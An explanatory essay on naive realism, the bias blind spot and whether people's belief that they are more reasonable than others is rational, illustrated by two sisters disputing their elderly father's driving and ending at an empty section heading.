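# Why each side in a disagreement thinks itself the more reasonable, and what this does to group discussion

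## What people believe about themselves and their opponents

People who disagree tend to hold matching beliefs about each other. Each thinks that he or she has looked at the matter and seen how it stands, and that the other person lacks some fact, reasons badly or has a motive for getting it wrong. Psychologists study this pattern mostly under the name *naive realism*. (Philosophers use the same phrase for a theory of perception, which is a separate subject.)

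For example, two sisters, Anna and Ruth, might disagree about whether their 81-year-old father should keep driving. Both know that he passed his last eye test, scraped the gatepost in March, and drives only to the shops and a friend's house. Anna, who lives nearby and rides with him most weeks, thinks he is fine on roads he knows. Ruth, a nurse on a trauma ward two hours away, thinks he should stop driving.

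### The three tenets of naive realism

Lee Ross and Andrew Ward, psychologists at Stanford University, gave the standard account in a 1996 chapter, *Naive Realism in Everyday Life*. It attributes three beliefs to the ordinary person:

1. I see things as they are.
2. Other reasonable people who have the same information will therefore agree with me.
3. Those who still disagree are uninformed, irrational or biased.

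Few people would endorse these assumptions if they saw them listed. Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003), in *Naïve Realism and Affirmative Action*, say that people often make them without much thought. The assumptions show in how people respond to disagreement. According to Sherman and colleagues, people typically first guess that the other person lacks information and will come round once informed. If the information changes nothing, they then suspect ideology, self-interest or some other distorting influence.

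Anna rings Ruth and describes last Tuesday's drive in detail, and Ruth sends Anna the accident figures for drivers over eighty. Each expects her evidence to settle the matter, but neither changes her mind. Anna concludes that Ruth can no longer think clearly about cars because she spends her days among crash victims. Ruth concludes that Anna wants their father to keep driving because she would otherwise have to take him to the shops. Each believes that she has looked at the evidence and that the other has a reason not to.

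Each sister can admit that experience has shaped her view and still think herself the more reasonable. Ruth thinks her work has improved her judgement, because she has seen the injuries cars cause. Sherman and colleagues observed this asymmetry in the American debate over affirmative action, the policy of giving weight to race or sex in admissions and hiring. People on each side granted that their own experience had influenced them, but they thought it had enlightened them, whereas their opponents' experience had biased them. Anna likewise regards her weekly rides as first-hand knowledge, while Ruth thinks they are why Anna has stopped noticing the danger.

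The third belief follows logically from the first two. If the facts produced my view, and would produce it in any reasonable person who had them, then someone without that view either lacks the facts or is not responding to them reasonably. But the premises leave out the possibility that I am the one who lacks a fact or has distorted it, and the possibility that the evidence about an 81-year-old with a clean eye test and a scraped gatepost allows more than one sensible reading. Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995) emphasize the second omission in *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*. People fill in what the facts leave open, a process psychologists call *construal*, without fully noticing that they do it.

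Part of the pattern is unavoidable, because holding a view means thinking the contrary view mistaken. In You Are Not So Smart's *Interview with Lee Ross from Episode 062*, Ross said he used to tell his students that he could state their politics without asking. Each was as liberal as it is reasonable to be, he told them, with naive people to the left and callous people to the right. He explained that this always worked because anyone who thought a more liberal position more sensible would already have moved there. But people can be mistaken without being unreasonable. Ruth may have weighed everything she knew carefully and still be wrong about her father. The third tenet goes further than holding an opinion requires, because it attributes the other person's error to a fault in that person.

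The second tenet also assumes that people have enough information to judge by, which they rarely check. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, give the example of a driver who honks at a stationary car ahead until a mother with a pushchair comes into view. Both drivers would agree to stop for her, but the one behind could not see her. To test whether people allow for such gaps, the researchers asked 1,261 Americans whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another. Some read arguments for both options, and the rest read only the arguments for one. Those who read only one side rated their information as adequate as the full-information group did, and were more confident in their recommendation (71 against 65 on a hundred-point scale). Most also expected a majority of other people to choose as they had.

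The same experiment gives some support to the hope behind Anna's phone call. Roughly a third of the people who read one side and then the other dropped their first recommendation, although the researchers had predicted that early opinions would be harder to shift. Unlike the sisters, these people were strangers to the school, with nothing at stake and no opponent to answer.

### Four claims that sound alike

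"I'm being reasonable and she isn't" can cover at least four different claims, and they do not stand or fall together:

- I judge better than most people.
- I am less biased than most people.
- I am the more reasonable party in this dispute.
- My opinion should count for more.

Nearly everyone in a group can be right to think their judgement is better than average, if "average" means the mean. Suppose ten people take a test of judgement, and nine score 80 while one scores 30. The mean is 75, so nine of the ten are above it. But at most half of a group can outrank most of the others, whatever the scores. If 80 per cent of people in a survey call themselves better than average, that does not by itself show that anyone is mistaken. Whether they can all be right depends on what the question asked and how the ability is spread.

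The same arithmetic applies to being less biased than most people, though this is a different quantity. Someone can be unbiased but know very little, or biased but well informed enough to get most things right. Ruth could admit that her ward has made her fearful of cars and still know more than Anna about how old drivers have accidents. People also tend to rate themselves as less biased than others, which is called the *bias blind spot*. *Bias in bias recognition* reports this tendency in people of differing age, gender, ethnicity and education.

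Claiming to be the more reasonable party in a dispute is different from claiming to be more reasonable than most people, because it compares only two people. Anna and Ruth may both judge better than nine-tenths of the population, but they cannot each be more reasonable than the other. If both say they are, at least one is wrong, and if they are equally reasonable, both are wrong. An observer can know this without knowing anything about their father or his driving. Across disputes where both sides make this claim, at least half of the claims are false. The exception is when the sisters mean different things by "reasonable". If Anna means "more considerate of what Dad wants" and Ruth means "more careful about risk", they can both be right, but they also disagree about what being reasonable involves.

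The claim that one's own opinion should count for more is about how to combine the two opinions. Suppose the sisters estimate the chance that their father will have an accident in the coming year, Anna at 2 per cent and Ruth at 10. If each then revises her estimate but gives her own first opinion a *self-weight* of 0.8 (the share of the final figure that comes from it), Anna ends at 3.6 per cent and Ruth at 8.4. Each has taken some account of the other's opinion, but they remain far apart. For a single family estimate, the two weights have to add up to 1, so the sisters cannot both have more than half.

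Being the more reasonable party also does not directly entitle a person's opinion to extra weight. A less careful person may have seen something the more careful one has not, which makes her opinion valuable evidence. People also sometimes want their opinion to count for more for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Anna may argue that she should have more say because she will be driving. That is a claim about who should decide, and it could be fair even if Ruth's estimate is better.

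### Early statements

Philosophers noticed that people are content with their own judgement well before anyone measured this. Descartes opens *Discourse on Method* (1637) by remarking that good sense is the most evenly distributed thing in the world, since even people who are hard to please in everything else do not want more of it than they have. He thought it unlikely that everyone was mistaken about this, and concluded that the power to tell true from false is naturally equal in all people and that opinions differ because people lead their thoughts along different paths.

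Thomas Hobbes made much the same argument in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651). People will grant that many others are wittier, more eloquent or more learned, he wrote, but will hardly believe that many are as wise as themselves. He thought this was because they see their own wit close at hand and other people's at a distance. He too took people's general satisfaction with their own wisdom as a sign that they have equal shares of it.

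People's satisfaction with their own good sense is poor evidence that they have equal shares of it. They can judge their good sense only by using it, so those with little may be as satisfied as those with plenty. If Descartes and Hobbes were right about equality, neither Anna nor Ruth would be the more reasonable. Descartes's explanation of why opinions differ, which does not assume a defect in anyone, has lasted better.

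In 1949, the social psychologist Gustav Ichheiser added an account of how people see their opponents. He wrote that people are perplexed when others see the world differently, and explain it by ascribing to them "some basic intellectual and moral defect", which implies that they themselves see things as they are. Robinson and colleagues use the passage as the epigraph to their paper. It contains most of the idea of naive realism, nearly half a century before Ross and Ward's chapter.

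### The Princeton and Dartmouth film

The best-known early evidence comes from a rough football game on 23 November 1951, in which Princeton beat Dartmouth. Princeton's star, Dick Kazmaier, left the field in the second quarter with a broken nose, and a Dartmouth player broke a leg in the third. Officials penalized Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25. Princeton's student newspaper claimed to be looking at the matter rationally and wrote that the Dartmouth psychology was not rational. Dartmouth's paper attributed Princeton's complaints to hurt feelings over an injured idol.

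Albert Hastorf taught at Dartmouth and Hadley Cantril at Princeton. A week after the game they gave a questionnaire to psychology students at both colleges, 163 at Dartmouth and 161 at Princeton. Later they showed a film of the game to smaller groups and asked them to mark every infraction of the rules as they watched. Hastorf and Cantril (1954), in *They Saw a Game*, reported these average counts:

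| Students watching | Infractions by Dartmouth | Infractions by Princeton |
|---|---|---|
| 48 at Dartmouth | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 49 at Princeton | 9.8 | 4.2 |

The two groups marked almost the same number of infractions by Princeton, but Princeton students marked more than twice as many by Dartmouth as Dartmouth students did. Princeton students also called about two of Dartmouth's infractions "flagrant" for every one they called "mild", but called only one of their own team's flagrant for every three they called mild.

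The questionnaire is closer to the third tenet, because it included a question about why people had accused Dartmouth of dirty play. Among Princeton students, 46 per cent said the purpose was to prevent a repetition, and 23 per cent mentioned the injury to their star. Among Dartmouth students, 2 per cent mentioned prevention and 70 per cent the injury. Dartmouth students therefore mostly attributed the accusations to a grudge, while Princeton students more often saw them as public-spirited.

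Hastorf and Cantril concluded that there is no game "out there" which people merely observe, but their figures do not require that conclusion. The two groups put Princeton's infractions at 4.2 and 4.4, so they were plainly watching the same game for much of the time. Nor do the figures show that both sides distorted the game equally. The study had no neutral viewers, and the officials' penalties fit the Princeton version rather better, although these are given in yards, which do not measure the number of fouls. Hastorf and Cantril declined to say who was to blame.

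It is also unclear how much the students differed in what they saw, rather than in what they judged to be against the rules. They marked a sheet when they thought something broke the rules, so a loyal student could have seen a late tackle clearly and let it pass. The study has still been widely cited as evidence of unwitting distortion in eyewitnesses, as Boon and Davies (1996) note in *Extra-stimulus influences on eyewitness perception and recall*. At least one Dartmouth alumnus, though, seems not to have seen the infractions at all. He watched the film after Princeton had sent it on, could not find the infractions he had heard about, and telegraphed the college to ask for the part he thought had been cut out.

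### What discussion might improve

Anna and Ruth will go on talking, as most people would advise. *Deliberation* is discussion in which people exchange reasons before they judge or decide. It may improve each member's judgement, for example by giving Anna a more accurate idea of the risk. It may also improve the group's decision, which here is what the family does about the car, and it may produce agreement.

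A discussion can produce one of these gains without the others. The sisters might wrongly agree to let their father drive because both are tired of arguing. They might settle on daytime driving only, a better plan than either began with, while each still thinks the other foolish. Or each might learn something from the other and correct her estimate, even if they never agree.

Ross spent some forty years helping to run dialogues between opposing groups in Northern Ireland and the Middle East. In his interview with You Are Not So Smart, he recalled many participants who wanted to explain to the other side how things really are, and some who wanted to understand how the other side thinks. He could not recall one who came because he suspected that his own facts or reasoning were wrong and hoped the other side would correct him. This is one man's recollection of people in unusually bitter conflicts,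 but it fits the sisters' phone calls. Anna has already decided that Ruth's accident figures come from working on a trauma ward, and Ruth has decided that Anna's account of Tuesday's drive comes from not wanting to be the chauffeur. If each person takes the other's reasons as signs of bias and discounts them, discussion may not correct anyone's errors.

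## How common the belief is, and when it is a mistake

Anna and Ruth each attribute the other's opinion to bias. Psychologists have mostly studied how common this habit is by asking people to compare themselves with an average person, which is a milder comparison than the one the sisters make with each other. Most people rate themselves as less biased than average, but it is harder to establish whether they are mistaken.

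### Bias in oneself and in others

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, first surveyed 24 Stanford students taking a course on misunderstanding and conflict. The students read descriptions of eight biases, each called a "tendency" or "effect" rather than a "bias". These included taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, and *reactive devaluation*, or thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it. The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each tendency, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly). They rated themselves lower on all eight, with an average of 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

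The middle of the scale, 5, stood for "somewhat", so these students admitted to a fair amount of bias but thought that other people had more. They rated one of their parents as about as biased as themselves.

Stanford students might be right to think that they reason better than the average American. The researchers therefore asked 30 students in the following year's class to compare themselves with their average classmate. The gap shrank from 1.44 points to 0.80 (5.05 for themselves, 5.85 for the classmate), and was statistically reliable for only four of the eight biases individually. In a third survey, 76 travellers waiting at San Francisco airport also rated themselves as less biased than the other travellers that day.

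Neither the classmates nor the travellers rated themselves as less prone than others to three other faults: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and the planning fallacy (expecting to finish a task sooner than one will). The classmates rated themselves slightly worse than their peers, though with so few people this could be chance. Pronin and colleagues had predicted this exception because people notice these faults in themselves, even if sometimes only after a deadline has passed.

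The airport survey included more biases so that the researchers could test this explanation. Six judges rated how aware people eventually become of each of 16 biases. Travellers claimed an advantage of about half a point on the less noticeable biases and almost none on the more noticeable ones. However, the judges mostly thought the less noticeable biases were also more discreditable, and the advantage travellers claimed was just as closely tied to how discreditable a bias was. The survey therefore cannot show whether travellers failed to notice their biases or were unwilling to admit them.

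These samples were small. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) later repeated the work with larger ones in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, running three experiments with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. They reported their results as *d*, the average gap between two ratings divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how much people vary. This lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. For biases, *d* was −1.00, and the minus sign means that people rated themselves lower than others. If individual gaps follow a bell curve, about 84 per cent of people rate themselves as less biased than others.

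For the three personal shortcomings d was −0.34, which on the same assumption means about 63 per cent. So people do seem to think they procrastinate a little less than others, and the original surveys were probably too small to detect this. The results fit only the weaker prediction, that the gap is larger for biases than for faults people can easily see in themselves.

### Two people judging the same test

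Pronin and colleagues also studied a situation closer to the sisters' quarrel. They put 40 Stanford students into pairs of strangers and gave them what they described as a test of social intelligence, which involved matching photographs to people's descriptions of themselves. One student in each pair, chosen at random, received a made-up score at the 80th percentile, and the other received a made-up score at the 30th. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score rated the test as more valid than the other student did.

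Everyone then read about the tendency to think better of tests one has done well on. They saw both partners' scores and opinions of the test, and rated how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion. In the 15 pairs that had shown this bias, people rated their partner as more influenced than themselves, with averages of 4.30 and 3.57 on a seven-point scale.

Each student in these pairs rated themselves and was rated by their partner, so the two averages describe the same thirty people and cannot both be right. As a group, the students were either too easy on themselves or too hard on their partners, but the experiment does not show which.

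The result is not especially strong. When the researchers asked instead how far each opinion reflected a "self-protective" tendency, the gap was smaller (4.07 against 3.67) and could have been chance. Most of the original gap came from the students with high scores, who gave their partners 5.00 and themselves 3.67, while those with low scores gave 3.60 and 3.40. A complaint about a test from someone who has just failed it looks like self-defence, apparently even to the person complaining, whereas approval from someone who has passed looks more like a plain opinion. Because the partners always had opposite results, nobody judged a person with the same score and the same view of the test, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap depended on disagreeing.

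### Other traits and other people

The bias blind spot is part of a broader pattern, the *better-than-average effect*, in which most people rate themselves above the average of their group on desirable traits. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, combined 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants and found an average effect size of d = 0.78. They saw little sign that leaving failed studies unpublished had inflated this figure. They describe a survey of about a million American school students taking a university entrance test, in which 85 per cent thought themselves above average at getting along with others. At the University of Nebraska, 94 per cent of teaching staff rated themselves above-average teachers.

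The effect varies with the trait and who is answering. Zell and colleagues found it larger for personality traits than for abilities, and larger among European-Americans than among East Asians. It reverses for some difficult skills. Pronin and colleagues mention that people tend to rate themselves below average at joke-telling and computer programming. Reasonableness is hard to define and few people are graded on it, so self-ratings of it probably resemble those for personality traits more than those for programming.

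People also think that others are more prejudiced than themselves. Narciso, Mendonça and Mata, in *A Meta‐Analysis of Self–Other Differences in Prejudice*, put the average gap at d = 0.71, and found it larger for judgements about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Results varied between studies far more than chance would produce, and the traits and groups compared did not account for most of this variation. The average is therefore a poor guide to what the next study will find. It also may not be very stable, since the preprint of the same meta-analysis put it at 0.48.

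Children as young as seven or eight show the bias blind spot. Elashi and Mills (2015), in *Developing the Bias Blind Spot*, told children aged seven to ten about biased behaviour, such as naming your best friend the winner of a contest when someone else did best. In the second of two experiments, 47 children rated how much they did such things and how much "a regular kid" did. They rated the regular kid 0.63 points higher on a three-point scale, compared with a gap of 0.20 for neutral behaviour like enjoying presents when it isn't your birthday. Older children rated themselves no less biased than younger children did, but rated the regular kid as more biased. In the first experiment, where the comparison was a named child, the age groups instead differed in how they rated themselves, so it is unclear what changes as children grow up.

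Professional training does not seem to stop people from trusting their own judgement too much. Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, surveyed 403 experienced forensic examiners from 21 countries. On the whole, the examiners regarded their judgements as nearly infallible and had a limited understanding of cognitive bias. Yet irrelevant information about a case can sway how people interpret forensic evidence. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite a similar finding, that doctors thought gifts from drug companies did not affect their own judgement but strongly affected their colleagues'.

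None of this work asked people whether their view on a particular issue was better than the alternatives, a conviction psychologists call *belief superiority*. Hall and Raimi (2018), in *Is belief superiority justified by superior knowledge?*, tested whether people who held this conviction on four political issues knew more about them. These people thought they were better informed, but knowledge tests showed that they had the largest gaps between what they thought they knew and what they did know.

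People who greatly overestimate their knowledge may know more than their opponents. If Ruth knows a good deal about accidents among older drivers but believes she knows nearly everything, she may still be better informed than Anna. Hall and Raimi's result is good evidence that people who feel superior overestimate their knowledge, but weaker evidence about whether they know more or less than the people they disagree with.

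### How a majority can rationally rate itself above average

The economists Benoît and Dubra (2011) showed in *Apparent Overconfidence* that most people in a group can rate themselves above average without any of them fooling themselves, even if "average" means the median, which only half the group can exceed. Researchers had long treated the opposite as obvious. The argument depends on people being unsure how good they are.

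Suppose that half of all people are sound judges and half are not. Nobody knows which kind they are, but everyone knows whether they have ever had an evident failure, such as being plainly wrong about something important. Sound judges have a 10 per cent chance of such a failure and the others a 50 per cent chance. Out of 100 people, we would expect:

| | Evident failure | No evident failure | Total |
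|---|---|---|---|
| Sound judges | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Others | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Seventy people have had no failure, and 45 of them are sound. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, each of the seventy should therefore believe:

P(sound, given no failure) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 0.64

If a researcher asks these people whether they are in the better half, all seventy should answer "probably". The twenty-five who are in the worse half have not reasoned badly, because they used the only evidence they have, which happens to be misleading.

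Such mistakes can also last. Lemoine (2024), in *Rationally misplaced confidence*, shows that when results depend on effort and ability together, rational people can remain overconfident or underconfident for a long time. Their beliefs about their ability affect how hard they try, which in turn affects how much they should learn from the outcome.

The same reasoning explains why people rate themselves below average at difficult tasks. Suppose that 50 people in a hundred are sound judges, who fail half the time, and that the other 50 always fail. Then 75 people would have failed, and each of them should put only a 33 per cent chance on being a sound judge.

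The less often failures come to light, the more people can rationally place themselves in the sounder half of judges, and the less confident they should be about it. Few people get a clear verdict on whether they were the unreasonable one in a family argument. Suppose the sounder half have only a 2 per cent chance of an evident failure and the other half 10 per cent. Then 94 people in a hundred have a clean record and can think themselves probably sound, but each should be only 52 per cent confident of it.

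### Testing whether people are overconfident

Most people in the example think they are probably sound, but the group's beliefs are correct on average. The seventy with clean records each give themselves a 64 per cent chance of being sound. The thirty with a failure give themselves 17 per cent, because only five of them are. Weighted by group size, the average is 0.45 + 0.05, or 50 per cent, which is the share of people who really are sound. In any group whose members start from the true share and revise their beliefs correctly, evidence can move individuals up or down, but the average stays at the true share.

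A researcher who wants to detect overconfidence should therefore ask people how likely they think they are to be in the top half, and check whether the answers average more than 50 per cent. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, did this with 74 students at Carnegie Mellon University. The students tried five practice questions, stated their chance of finishing in the top half on a quiz of easy logic and maths puzzles, and then took the quiz. Under the payment rule, students had the best chance of winning ten dollars if they stated their true belief. The average answer was 67.2 per cent, well above what the rational account allows.

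The excess came mainly from students who had done moderately well in the practice. Those who got all five questions right gave themselves, on average, a 71 per cent chance of finishing in the top half, and 71 per cent of them did. Those who got three or four right gave themselves nearly the same chance, but only about 40 per cent of them finished in the top half.

In another experiment the same researchers offered 129 people a choice between betting on their own quiz score and betting on a draw from a bag of poker chips. When the draw gave a 50 per cent chance of winning, 74 per cent preferred to bet that they would finish in the top half. This is consistent with everyone being rational, though older studies would have counted it as overconfidence. About half also preferred a bet on finishing in the top 30 per cent to an even chance from the bag. This could be rational too, because up to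 60 per cent of people can have at least an even chance of being in the top 30 per cent. But at least half of those who bet on finishing in the top 30 per cent should then have won, and when the researchers marked the quizzes, only 33 per cent had.

Benoît and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Some people enjoy betting on themselves and may do so even when they expect to lose. In the experiment with stated probabilities, overstating one's chance by 30 percentage points cost less than 54 cents on average, so participants lost little money by flattering themselves. And if a quiz is easier than people expect, they may take a good practice score as a sign of talent, even though everyone else did just as well. The researchers tried to prevent this by telling participants how earlier groups had scored. They also note that two experiments by other teams used a proper test and found no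 overconfidence, and they conclude that we still don't know how common the error is.

Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2013) reached a firmer conclusion in a larger study, *Overconfidence and Social Signalling*, which used two tests of cognitive ability to reject the rational account. Their earlier working paper, *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias* (2010), gives the details. The participants were 1,063 trainee truck drivers in the American Midwest, who took the tests in groups of twenty to thirty after more than a week of training together. The drivers predicted which fifth of the group their scores would fall in and earned two dollars if they were right. Well over 60 per cent chose the top two fifths.

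That alone proves nothing, for the reason Benoît and Dubra gave. But a driver who wants the two dollars should choose the fifth he is most likely to be in, given what he knows. If the drivers do this correctly, those who choose the middle fifth should come from the middle fifth more often than from any other. In the numeracy test, 18 per cent of the drivers who were really in the middle fifth placed themselves there, compared with 40 per cent of those in the bottom fifth. A driver who placed himself in the middle fifth was therefore more likely to be in the bottom fifth, and would have had a better chance of winning the money if he had chosen that instead. On each of the two tests, a mismatch as large as the one observed would arise less than one time in a hundred if the rational account were true.

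Burks and colleagues could not tell from this whether the drivers had misjudged themselves or had said something they did not quite believe. Among drivers who scored above the median on a scale of social dominance, 55 per cent placed themselves in the top fifth on the intelligence test, compared with 33 per cent of the rest. In both groups, 20 per cent actually scored in the top fifth. The confident drivers were also more likely to ask for their results, which would be odd if they were protecting a flattering illusion. Burks and colleagues therefore think that overconfidence has more to do with impressing others than with protecting one's self-image. If so, some of the people who tell a researcher that they are less biased than others may be saying it partly to impress.

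These experiments needed a quiz that could be marked, and no such quiz exists for reasonableness. The older ratings of bias still allow a rough check. The 30 classmates in Pronin's study rated themselves and their average classmate on the same scale. If all the ratings were well-founded estimates, the two averages should have matched, for the same reason that the probabilities above average 50 per cent, but they differed by 0.80.

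The students may not have been reporting averages. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *Overconfidence?*, imagine a woman who is unsure of her own reaction time. She should place herself in the sixth tenth of the population if she uses her average estimate, the seventh if she uses her median, and the eighth if she uses the most likely value. Any of these is an acceptable answer to a question that asks for one number. The classmates' gap probably contains some real error, since nobody has shown that choices of this kind would produce all of it, but we can't tell how much from the ratings alone.

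### Two people with equally good records

The rational account explains how most people can think themselves better than average, but it does much less to justify two people who each claim to be sounder than the other. Suppose Anna and her sister Ruth both know that neither has had an evident failure. Anna should then give herself a 64 per cent chance of being a sound judge, and give Ruth the same. If the two chances are independent, there is a 23 per cent chance (0.64 × 0.36) that Anna is sound and Ruth is not, and the same chance of the reverse. In the remaining 54 per cent of cases, they are both sound or both unsound. Anna's clean record is therefore a reason to think well of her own judgement, but not to rank it above Ruth's.

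If each sister knows only her own record, however, each can reasonably favour herself. Anna would put the chance that she is sound at 64 per cent and the chance that Ruth is sound at 50 per cent, because she has no evidence about Ruth. She would then think it more likely that she alone is sound (32 per cent) than that Ruth alone is (18 per cent), and Ruth could think the reverse with equal justification. Benoît and Dubra make a similar point about business rivals. They criticize an economist for writing that two firms cannot both think themselves the more likely to have the most skill, when both can if each has evidence that the other lacks. Once the sisters compare records and find them equally clean, neither has any reason to favour herself.

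Anna's claim would need their records to differ. If Ruth had had an evident failure and Anna had not, there would be a 54 per cent chance that only Anna was sound and a 6 per cent chance that only Ruth was. Ruth's opinion of their father's driving is not yet an evident failure, however wrong Anna may feel it is, because nothing has happened to show which of them is wrong. Ruth could count Anna's opinion as a failure on the same grounds.

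## How the same facts come to favour each person's own view

Anna and Ruth can draw opposite conclusions about their father without either being dishonest or careless. Each starts with some of the facts, fills in the rest by interpretation, and assumes any sensible person would see the same picture. Psychologists have mostly tested these steps one at a time, so the case for the whole sequence depends on combining their experiments.

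### Seeing part of the facts

When Anna sees her father drive, she is almost always beside him, and Ruth doesn't treat the older drivers who get home safely. Each has seen a sample of the facts that favours her view, though neither chose it for that purpose.

In their school experiment, Gehlbach and colleagues randomly assigned the arguments people read, so the results show how much such a sample matters. About 88 per cent of those who read only the arguments for merging the two schools recommended a merger, compared with 55 per cent of those who read both sides and about 23 per cent of those who read only the arguments for staying separate.

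Some of these people then read the other half. Afterwards they recommended a merger about as often as people who had read everything from the start, so in this case the disagreement came from missing information. Gehlbach and colleagues contrast this with a 1979 study of capital punishment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, in which people with opposed views read about the same evidence and their views did not converge. Gehlbach and colleagues suspect that the results differed because of people's prior opinions, since nobody had a settled opinion about the fictional school beforehand.

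Their finding that people with half the arguments felt just as well informed needs some care, because the rating combined five qualities, including whether the information was relevant, believable and trustworthy. Someone who has read three good arguments for a merger can truthfully call them relevant and trustworthy without claiming that there are no others. But the researchers also asked directly whether people understood enough of the key details to make a good decision. People answered about two-thirds of the way up the scale however much they had read, though they also said they had some questions left.

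Gehlbach and colleagues expected the objection that people can't notice arguments are missing if they have no way of knowing about them. They answer that people are often in that position in everyday life too. This seems right, but it makes the error fairly mild, because these people reasoned sensibly from what they had and did not ask what else there might be.

### Filling in the rest

People also add to the facts they have. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident. They asked some how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, and asked others the same question with the word "hit". A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), a set of lecture notes, reports that 32 per cent of the "smashed" group remembered glass, compared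 with 14 per cent of the "hit" group and 12 per cent of people who had not been asked about speed.

Cars that smash into each other often leave glass on the road, so these people made a reasonable guess, but they mistakenly reported it as something they had seen. Most of the "smashed" group did not make this mistake, so a single word has only a modest effect. The sisters have had far more than one word to base their guesses on. Neither of them was there, but when Ruth hears about the gatepost, she may picture her father pressing the wrong pedal. Anna, who knows how narrow the gate is, may picture a car creeping through it at walking pace.

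People don't notice the mind doing this even when they know that it does. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) compare the experience to seeing colour. People who have learned that colour depends partly on their own eyes and brains still see a yellow wall as simply yellow. Pronin and her colleagues think that people experience political issues and other people's behaviour in much the same way. The analogy doesn't prove anything about political opinions, but it does explain how someone could accept the theory of construal and still feel that she just sees what is there.

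In a 1990 experiment for her doctorate at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton tested whether people can allow for what they have added. The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners* and a page of notes with the same title summarize it. Newton gave tappers a list of 25 well-known songs, such as "Happy Birthday to You". Each tapper chose a song and tapped its rhythm on a table, and a listener tried to name it. Tappers predicted that listeners would name half of the songs. Listeners named three out of 120, or 2.5 per cent.

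A tapper hears the tune in her head as she knocks, while the listener hears only knocking. The tapper knows this but still can't work out how the knocking sounds without the tune. Some of the error in her prediction may instead arise because few people have played this game, so they may not know how hard it is. Predictions from people who heard the knocking without knowing the song would help to separate the two causes.

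The tappers and listeners also weren't arguing, and the tapper knew that the listener couldn't hear the tune. In an argument, each person has something in mind that the other lacks, and neither realises that the other lacks it. When Anna says that their father "drove beautifully on Tuesday", she remembers him waiting patiently for a cyclist and reversing neatly into a space. Ruth hears only the words, and they come from a sister who wants him to keep driving.

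### Taking the result for what anyone would see

If I don't notice what I have added, I will expect other people to reach the same view. Gehlbach and colleagues asked people what percentage of others would make the same recommendation as they had. Those who had read both sides said 62 per cent on average. But this group split 55 to 45. If everyone had known the split, those in favour of merging would have answered 55 and the rest 45, and the average answer would have been:

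(0.55 × 55) + (0.45 × 45) = 50.5

People who had read all the arguments still overestimated agreement by about eleven points. Those who had read only one side expected 65 to 68 per cent agreement. It's harder to say whether they were wrong, because most people who read the same article did agree with them, and the question did not specify what the imagined others had read.

The same expectation affects how people judge a third party who reports on the dispute. In 1985 Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same American television news coverage of the 1982 Beirut massacre. Each group thought the coverage was slanted against its side. Psychologists call this the *hostile media* effect.

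Both sides could think the coverage was biased against them even if everyone perceived it accurately. Suppose one viewer thinks the other side deserves 80 per cent of the blame, and the news divides the blame equally. By her standard, the report gives the other side 30 points too little blame. A viewer with the opposite opinion will find it unfair by 30 points in the other direction. They agree about what the report contained but not about what would have been fair. Viewers may also notice and remember different parts of a broadcast, as the Princeton and Dartmouth students perhaps did with their football film. We can't tell from either explanation whether the coverage was fair. One group could have been right that it was slanted against them, but it can't, on balance, have been slanted against both.

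Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, suggest that the hostile media effect and the bias blind spot have the same source. In their account, people start from the belief "I make correct assessments of the world" and then handle new information in ways that fit it. If my assessment is correct, a report that differs from it must be biased, and so must a person who disagrees with it. Oeberst and Imhoff offer this as a proposal for discussion and accept that other causes may contribute. People don't need to want a conclusion to read the facts in its favour. Oeberst and Imhoff cite many experiments in which people favoured information that fitted a hypothesis even though they had nothing to gain if it was true.

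People's expectations can even change the facts they collect. Autor describes a 2003 experiment by Saul Kassin and colleagues in which people played detectives questioning suspects about a staged theft. The researchers told some detectives that 80 per cent of suspects were guilty and told others 20 per cent. People who later listened to recordings of the interviews judged 40 per cent of suspects guilty when the detective had expected guilt, and 30 per cent when the detective had expected innocence. The gap falls a little short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p < 0.08), but listeners also found the first group of suspects more defensive. In the same way, if Ruth grips the door handle while her father drives, he may well drive worse than he does for Anna, so Ruth would see worse driving than Anna does.

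### When one answer suits a person better

Unlike the people discussed so far, the sisters have something to gain, since Anna will have to do the driving if their father stops. David Messick and Keith Sentis (1979) studied how a personal stake affects people's sense of fair pay. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports their figures. Messick and Sentis told people that one worker had spent seven hours on a task and received $25, and asked how much another worker who had spent ten hours on it should get. People cast as the ten-hour worker said $35.24 on average, while those cast as the seven-hour worker said $30.29.

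These two figures are close to what familiar ideas of fairness would give. Equal hourly pay would mean $35.71 for the ten-hour worker, which is almost what the people in that position asked for. Equal total pay would mean $25. The midpoint between the two is $30.36, almost exactly the seven-hour workers' average. About half of them may have chosen each rule, or most may have compromised, and we can't tell which from the average alone. Either way, they could arrive at that average without denying any fact or inventing a principle, just by finding equal total pay somewhat more persuasive than they would have after working ten hours.

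### Two readings of one court file

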